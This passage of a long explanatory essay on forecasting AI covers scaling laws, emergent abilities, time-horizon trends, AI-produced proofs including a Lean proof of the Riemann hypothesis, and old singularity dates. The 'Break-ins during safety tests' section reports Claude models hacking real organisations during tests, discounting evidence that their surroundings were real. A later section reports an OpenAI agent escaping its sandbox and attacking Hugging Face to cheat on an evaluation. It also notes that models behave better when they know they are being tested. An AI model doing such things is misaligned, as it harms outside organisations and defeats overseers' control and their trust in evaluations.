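Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, *F* is the floor, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. Suppose *F* is 0.5, *A* is 1, α is 0.05, and *C* is measured in multiples of some starting amount. The loss starts at 1.5. Ten times the computation lowers it to 1.39, and a hundred times lowers it to 1.29. Halving the part above the floor takes a million times the computation. The exponent is small in many real experiments too, so developers need much more computation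 for a modest improvement.

A developer can fit the formula's constants on small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. The estimate assumes that the method stays the same and that model size and data grow together. A model too small for its data can't represent everything in it, and one too large doesn't get enough training.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

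Ganguli and colleagues, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), pointed out that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities and outputs. They thought the predictable loss encouraged companies to build larger models, while the unpredictability made it hard to foresee what would happen when people used them.

Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They said nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. On some tasks, such as reasoning in several steps, models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

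In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, any mistake makes it wrong, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. At 50 per cent per token, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80 per cent it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. A graph of correct answers would stay near zero and then rise sharply, although the model had been improving steadily at each token.

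Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objected that some smooth scores do not measure the ability in question. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. But neither model has learned which answers go with which questions, so a smooth improvement from one score to the other would not show a growing ability to answer them.

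Du's group found that some abilities appeared only once pretraining loss fell below a certain point, even when measured with continuous scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also lists tasks where changing the score does not remove the jump in performance, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. Schaeffer's explanation therefore seems right for only some tasks.

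Where it is right, a forecaster could in principle have seen the jump coming by tracking the probability that smaller models gave each token, but only if somebody had thought to test the ability beforehand. Where Du is right, small models are less help, because all those above the critical loss perform at chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews work by other researchers, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This may explain an ability after it has appeared, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict the model size at which the ability will appear.

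### Forecasts of time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress in human working time. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's time horizon is the length of task, as timed for people, that it completes in 50% of attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

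People had forecast growth of this kind, but their estimates of its rate were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but progress was slower. He put the historical doubling time at about 210 days. Extending that rate from March 2025 would have given a horizon of seven or eight hours by November 2026, less than a third of what METR measured on its new tasks.

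Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a more careful forecast in January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February a new model had a horizon of roughly 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her January figure was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The November figure of 27 hours is far closer to her January forecast. The comparison is not quite fair, because her second guess concerned the kind of task in METR's older collection, but it shows how easily one surprising result can lead a forecaster to overcorrect.

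The February figure was also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, even though it had just raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

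Hours of human work are also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, for these systems, tasks that take people thirty minutes are only slightly harder than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can stay steady even when the systems' rate of improvement changes greatly.

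Performance on these tasks is also a weaker guide to ordinary work than the unit suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons estimated from public benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

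### Two trends that broke

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd counted 37 of these benchmarks in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index lets people compare models even when older tests have become too easy to show differences between them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to early results on the index, METR's horizons and two other measures, then checked how well the curves predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, which were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It had not sped up on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Two straight lines described the acceleration best, one for ordinary models and another two to three times as steep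 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the speed explosion in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, but it was not the best fit.

The cause of the more recent acceleration is disputed. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the professional AI forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called this level of AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected" and brought their forecast dates forward. In late 2026, nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation on LessWrong, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the index had started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when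 it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's had done the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have reached the same improvement a year later. If so, AI contributes less to its own development than METR estimated, and the case that an intelligence explosion is already under way is weaker.

The other break was in pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to the 13 models in the record and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

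| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Doubled about every 210 days | Doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Epoch index, leading models | Steady rise until mid-to-late 2024 | About twice as steep |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year, 2022 to early 2026 | Falling 0.156 a year since February 2026 |

The scaling formula does not predict the last row. If the method stays the same and computation grows by a constant factor each year, the yearly fall in loss should shrink. The last row doesn't contradict the formula, because a better method changes the constants, but the formula can't be used to predict when somebody will find one. Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at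 once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup was smaller, so OpenAI's delay may not be the whole explanation.

The models had nevertheless improved a great deal while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss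 began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index showed a matching acceleration. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem, which the loss doesn't measure.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not have shown which capabilities the model would have, and that was what people most wanted to know. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures correspond to a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token. The rise from 40 to 47 per cent gives no sign that a model would start proving new theorems. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities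 would fall where" on this scale. That makes it harder to use loss as a safety limit, as Pachocki proposes. Companies could agree to stop at a particular loss until they were better at monitoring their models, but they would be guessing which dangerous abilities would appear before that point and which after it.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict what it will do. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and had access. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work, as is standard in these tests.

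The testers expected Claude to attack computers in the exercise, but not real ones. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a production database, another scanned about 9,000 targets, and a third published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. The designers were wrong about what the system could reach, as with Bird and Layzell's oscillator, which picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

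That mistake only partly explains what the models did, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in reports on earlier models, but it had not foreseen that they would combine with a configuration error to produce these acts.

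Anthropic didn't notice the incidents at the time either. It began looking through its records only after OpenAI disclosed similar break-ins by its own models in July. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). At that rate, someone who checked 5,000 random runs would have had about an 81 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Models typically behave better when they know they are being tested, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes, and this makes their behaviour even harder to predict.

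Vinge, and Yudkowsky in 1996, expected people to stop understanding machines once the machines were more intelligent than people. By 2022, language models were surprising their makers while still failing at much that an ordinary adult finds easy. Wiener's 1960 warning about learning machines came closer to what happened, because it did not require the machines to exceed human intelligence. It applies to language models because their makers choose the training method but not what the models learn from it.

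Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose overall properties are predictable even though its individual molecules are not. This comparison fits language models better than Vinge's event horizon. Forecasters could extrapolate the averages, often to within a factor of a few, but nobody could predict which run of Claude would leave its test. The comparison understates the effect of individual runs, though, because one unusual molecule doesn't noticeably change a room's temperature, while six runs compromised three organisations.

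## Whether people can follow the mathematics that AI produced in 2025 and 2026

A mathematical proof contains all the reasons for its conclusion in writing. If an AI system finds a proof that people looked for and missed, mathematicians can try to read it. This is the nearest thing yet to a test of whether people can understand thoughts they could not produce.

Little of the mathematics that AI produced in 2025 was hard enough to test whether people can follow it. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

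In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, human researchers had adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture. Adapting the technique is better evidence of understanding than checking the original argument line by line, because it is hard to adapt a method without knowing why it works.

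### An algorithm that two experts had nearly found

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and computer scientists came to assume nobody would. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

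*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions in October with an algorithm that Claude discovered, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. On a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the result matters only for theory.

The algorithm relies on earlier work that turned both problems into counting triangles in a sparse network. This amounts to multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product are wanted. A method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes every entry, and the new algorithm skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted ones. This would save too little with most multiplication methods, but Coppersmith's uses an algebraic identity, due to Arnold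 Schönhage, whose structure makes the saving large enough.

The ingredients were therefore more than forty years old, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They worked to understand Claude's algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. This fits the universality argument well, though they were unusually well placed to follow the idea, since Vassilevska Williams had co-written one of the earlier results the paper uses.

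### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians can now be sure of a result before reading its proof. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof but does not explain why the theorem is true.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard would ask of an AI's Lean proof: does the Lean version of the theorem mean the same as the ordinary one, does the file compile, is its final result really that theorem, and does it get past the kernel only by exploiting a bug? Software can do most of the checking for the last three. The first requires a person who understands the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

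Claude verified the main results of the paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams in Lean. It has also written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct, Claude worked largely on its own, and the proof took eleven days and more than thirteen million lines. Mathematicians already understood a proof of this theorem. Referees had found a gap in the one that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel and the formal statement of the theorem can now accept it without reading either proof.

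A written explanation does not always let people understand a computer-checked proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a reader could master the written argument and still not understand the one that Lean's kernel accepted.

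Some human proofs were already too long, in practice, for one person to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic components of all finite groups, which are algebraic descriptions of symmetry. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages, which would take four years to read at ten pages a day. Fukui notes that about a hundred authors wrote it across hundreds of articles and that no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but in 2004 two of them closed a gap that took more than 1,200 further pages to fix.

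Formally checking such a proof does not make it easier to grasp. In 2012 mathematicians finished a formal check of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a central part of the classification that concerns groups with an odd number of elements. The check made that part more certain but did not help anyone grasp the whole proof. People can write a proof that is too much for any one person to understand, so if an AI's proof is equally difficult, that is not in itself a sign of superhuman thought.

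### The Riemann hypothesis in seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It implies that prime numbers never stray far from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records one set of checks, in which an independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the result the next day.

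Fukui reports that Alpöge himself had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge wrote that a text version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would still take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day.

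Much of the length had little to do with the difficulty of the idea. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof, and the rest builds tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library had never contained. Volunteers trying to delete unused code could remove about 8 per cent at most. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewrite, made with Claude, that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. At the original's ratio of code to text, that is roughly 300 pages, or a month's reading. The true figure is probably higher, since compact code tends to need more explanation per line.

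People could describe the overall strategy almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide that appeared within two days, sets it out in three stages:

1. Throughout long stretches of numbers *x*, certain sums over the primes stay below a bound that grows only slightly faster than √*x*.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push such a sum above the bound somewhere in those stretches, so there are no zeros there.
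3. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. To obtain the bound for primes up to *x*, the proof uses a chain of about √*x* "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Fukui reports that the length of the chain especially struck Alpöge. The approach adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, thought on a first look that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that connects number theory with other fields. Specialists already know much of that material, though few know all of it.

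It is less clear how new the central idea is. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Four days after the release, Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, described the proof as still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it would yield ideas for other areas.

The first attempts to write out the proof for people did not fully explain its hardest part. By 22 November, Rubinstein (2026) had written a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the central inequality, but the inequality depends on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation on 2 December and also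 left the essential arithmetic bound unproved. Twelve days after the release, mathematicians could explain why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but these accounts did not explain why the bound holds.

Twelve days is a short time, but a smaller result about the same function gives some idea of what mathematicians can do with a proof in a few months. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman posted a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that the function's derivative is not zero there. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* credits the advance to an unreleased version of Claude. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35 per cent by Knausgård from October. Mathematicians could evidently build on the result, although Lamzouri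 or Knausgård may have had help from AI.

### Hopes and fears among mathematicians

Tao has followed some of this work with help from the people involved. In September, before the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that solutions of several fluid equations can break down in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him by telephone. Tao then summarised the strategy in a few sentences: add small, rapid ripples to a flow, let the slower motion amplify them until they take over, and repeat. The method came from two human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also spent weeks rewriting the AI's contributions, so the telephone call shows that the ideas were intelligible once somebody had done that work.

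On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were. Two were about different sets of fluid equations. The first was readable, and the second was readable in a technical sense but needed more work. The Riemann proof came last. He expected it to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

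Tao (2026) had also warned in early September that an AI-generated solution to a famous problem might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". McBurnett quotes his proposed remedy, that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for exposition, refereeing and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it has to give them insight. By this definition, a Lean file that nobody understands is not yet a proof. The theorem is no less certain under this definition, but mathematicians still lacked that understanding and insight after the kernels had checked the file.

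*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37 and suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. If so, people could fall behind even if they can understand each proof. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October, and reading each one takes the right training and several weeks.

In June, before that release, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten problems. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the systems between them earned a passing grade on seven, and that some mathematicians feared for the existence of the discipline. This fear doesn't show whether they could follow the mathematics, because someone can understand an AI's proof and still expect AI to end their career.

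### Sullivan's steps and Yudkowsky's barrier

In his version of the universality argument, Damien Sullivan reasoned that people could understand a superhuman mind's thinking because they could carry out every step of it. The Riemann proof makes that inference doubtful. A patient person could check any one step in the Lean file by hand, and several programs checked them all, yet Buzzard could still say that nobody knew why the theorem was true. Yudkowsky was right on this point. Checking a proof is also much easier than simulating the mind that found it, so the gap between following the steps and understanding them would presumably be wider for the simulation.

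Yudkowsky's more ambitious claim has less support, because none of these cases is an example of the small but densely connected model that he thought no human could grasp. Length, missing explanation and the number of specialised theories involved have held readers back so far, and people can reduce all three. Sernau's rewrite allows a better test. If number theorists who know the background spend years on a few hundred pages and still cannot see why the bound holds, Yudkowsky's claim will look much stronger.

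Even that would not be conclusive, since people can also fail to follow each other's proofs. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of another famous conjecture in 2012, and a journal published it in 2021. Fukui notes that mathematicians in general still have not accepted it. Two leading experts reported a gap that they thought no small change could fix, and Mochizuki replied that they had misread him.

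Success in following these proofs would not prove the universality argument either. Finished proofs are probably the easiest superhuman thoughts to follow, because every step must be justified from agreed definitions. Claude also learned mathematics from human writing, and its Lean proofs use definitions that people wrote. AlphaZero's chess plans came with no such justification, and the grandmasters who studied them learned only some of the ideas. A superintelligence's plan for an economy might be even harder to follow, since it would depend on many judgements about people and events that no proof checker could verify.

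A proof also leaves out most of the thinking that led to it. Mathematicians may come to understand exactly why a chain of √*x* theta lifts gives the bound but still not know what made Claude suggest that length.

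## The old dates checked, and how writers since 2024 describe superintelligence

The mathematical results of 2026 came within the period when Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to appear. But a superintelligence has to exceed the best people in practically every field, and by December 2026 nobody had shown a machine that did.

| Who and when | What should happen | By when | Position in December 2026 |
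|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, early targets | The Singularity | 2005, then 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The end of the halving series | 2021 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, or arguable |
| Vinge, 1993 | The Singularity, or he would be surprised | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
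| Moravec, 1998 | Affordable computers as powerful as the brain | 2020s | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

All the wrong dates were too early, partly because the table lists enthusiasts, who were the most willing to name a date. Sceptics expected narrower achievements to come later than they did. For example, many people thought computers would need another century to master Go.

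The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He predicted only that people would have the "means" to create superhuman intelligence by then, so he may have been right if creating it turns out to mostly require scaling up and refining the methods of 2023. His other forecast runs through 2030.

### Hardware arrived long before the minds

Moravec's date held up best. His 1998 estimate for the brain was 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second in 2005. A $1,999 graphics card released in 2025 does about as many. Yet the supercomputer reached Moravec's figure seventeen years before ChatGPT appeared, and nobody could make it think. Chislenko had warned in 1998 that more speed would only give us very fast insects.

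How close Kurzweil's price forecast is to being met depends on which operations one counts. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The same graphics card would have to deliver roughly 2,000 times more calculations per dollar to reach that figure, or about 60 times more if one counts the crude four-bit operations that many AI programs can use. His 2005 book doesn't settle which kind of operation a brain's calculations resemble.

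In December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, and that computing power was a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than people had expected.

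A human brain would need about 320 years, or four lifetimes, to perform the 10²⁶ operations used to train one of these models if Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second is right. On Moravec's lower estimate, it would need about 32,000 years, or four hundred lifetimes.

The finding covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out. The figure also excludes the experiments that produced a model's algorithms, which need chips too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

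Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (computing for research)⁰·⁴⁵.

Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and computing doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing, so some of the gain that people credit to AI assistance comes from the extra computing. Tadepalli puts AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, whereas METR had put it at about 80 per cent.

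Hardware still matters, but operations per second are a bad measure of how capable a mind is. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress to algorithms, which Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 leaves out.

### Vinge's signs, and the pace he feared

Vinge kept revising his account after the 1998 exchange. In slides for a September 2005 talk, he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe (Vinge 2005). He described what lay beyond it as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", a comparison like the one he had settled for in 1998. He also said that a singularity requires only the loss of some regularity, and that nothing has to become infinite. He still considered the rise of humans within the animal kingdom the closest analogy he could find.

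The slides list symptoms that would suggest the Singularity was not coming: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would lag behind Moore's Law, and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research. Demand has instead outpaced Moore's Law. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

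The sign he proposed in 1998, unpredictable systems that engineers describe in biological terms, has largely appeared. Engineers now commonly say that they grow language models, and a 2025 Anthropic study of one model's inner workings is titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Vinge's rival hypothesis, that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, is roughly right for a fixed training method, but it does not account for how much people, and later machines, would improve the methods.

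His 1993 symptoms have mixed results:

- Automation has reached very high-level work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. In February it was under 1 per cent. But the general technological unemployment that Vinge expected has not followed.
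- Radical ideas have become commonplace, though not quickly. Fears that Good's readers met in a technical article in 1965 now come from members of AI companies' boards.
- Comic-book writers' difficulty in astonishing an audience has presumably grown now that anyone can generate a convincing film clip, but this says little about superhuman intelligence.

The rapid transition Vinge thought likely has not happened so far. In 1993 he thought the change might take hours. In 2005 he still considered a "hard takeoff", perhaps taking less than 100 hours and coming without obvious warning, plausible and even likely. He compared it to an avalanche and found it hard to be optimistic about. The alternative was a "soft takeoff" over years, in which people might disagree about when the transition had begun or ended.

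Events look more like a soft takeoff. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, a remarkable change but far slower than a takeoff in 100 hours. Outsiders can't easily check the finding, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A slow start also doesn't rule out a much faster takeoff later. Vinge wanted a soft takeoff so that people could use the same tools to keep up as the runaway approached.

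### Altman and the singularity that feels ordinary

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, found the phrase "a bit lofty". Three thousand days from then would end in December 2032. Nine months later, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He added that it was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected people to get used to each wonder and ask for the next.

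Vinge used the event horizon to mean a boundary that people outside cannot see past. Altman uses it to describe the experience of crossing. Someone who falls into a large black hole may notice nothing special at the horizon, though they cannot return. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his essay's claim that "from a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit". The image now means irreversible change and no longer implies ignorance of what lies ahead. Altman made dated forecasts in the same essay, including that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find novel insights, which it did in mathematics.

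According to the essay, nobody knows how far machines can go beyond the human level. Its confident claims are about how life will feel along the way. The blogger thezvi objected to those claims in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, writing that the default is for things not to be fine. The experience of the early years is weak evidence either way, because a gradual rise in capability would feel ordinary at first whether it ended well or badly.

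By July 2026 Altman was saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." An agent running on two OpenAI models had just escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Brian Jackson, an analyst who disagreed with Altman. Jackson thought a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Vinge's singularity requires minds smarter than ours, and neither a takeoff that feels ordinary nor an escape from a sandbox establishes that such minds exist. Vinge did, however, expect people to argue over whether the singularity had begun if the takeoff was soft.

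### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoided the word "singularity" when describing the future he hoped for. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. By December 2026, AI had met parts of his description, such as proving famous unsolved theorems.

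In Bostrom's terms, Amodei's "country of geniuses" is mostly a speed and collective superintelligence. Its members resemble the best humans, and the essay's argument doesn't require them to have thoughts that no human could follow.

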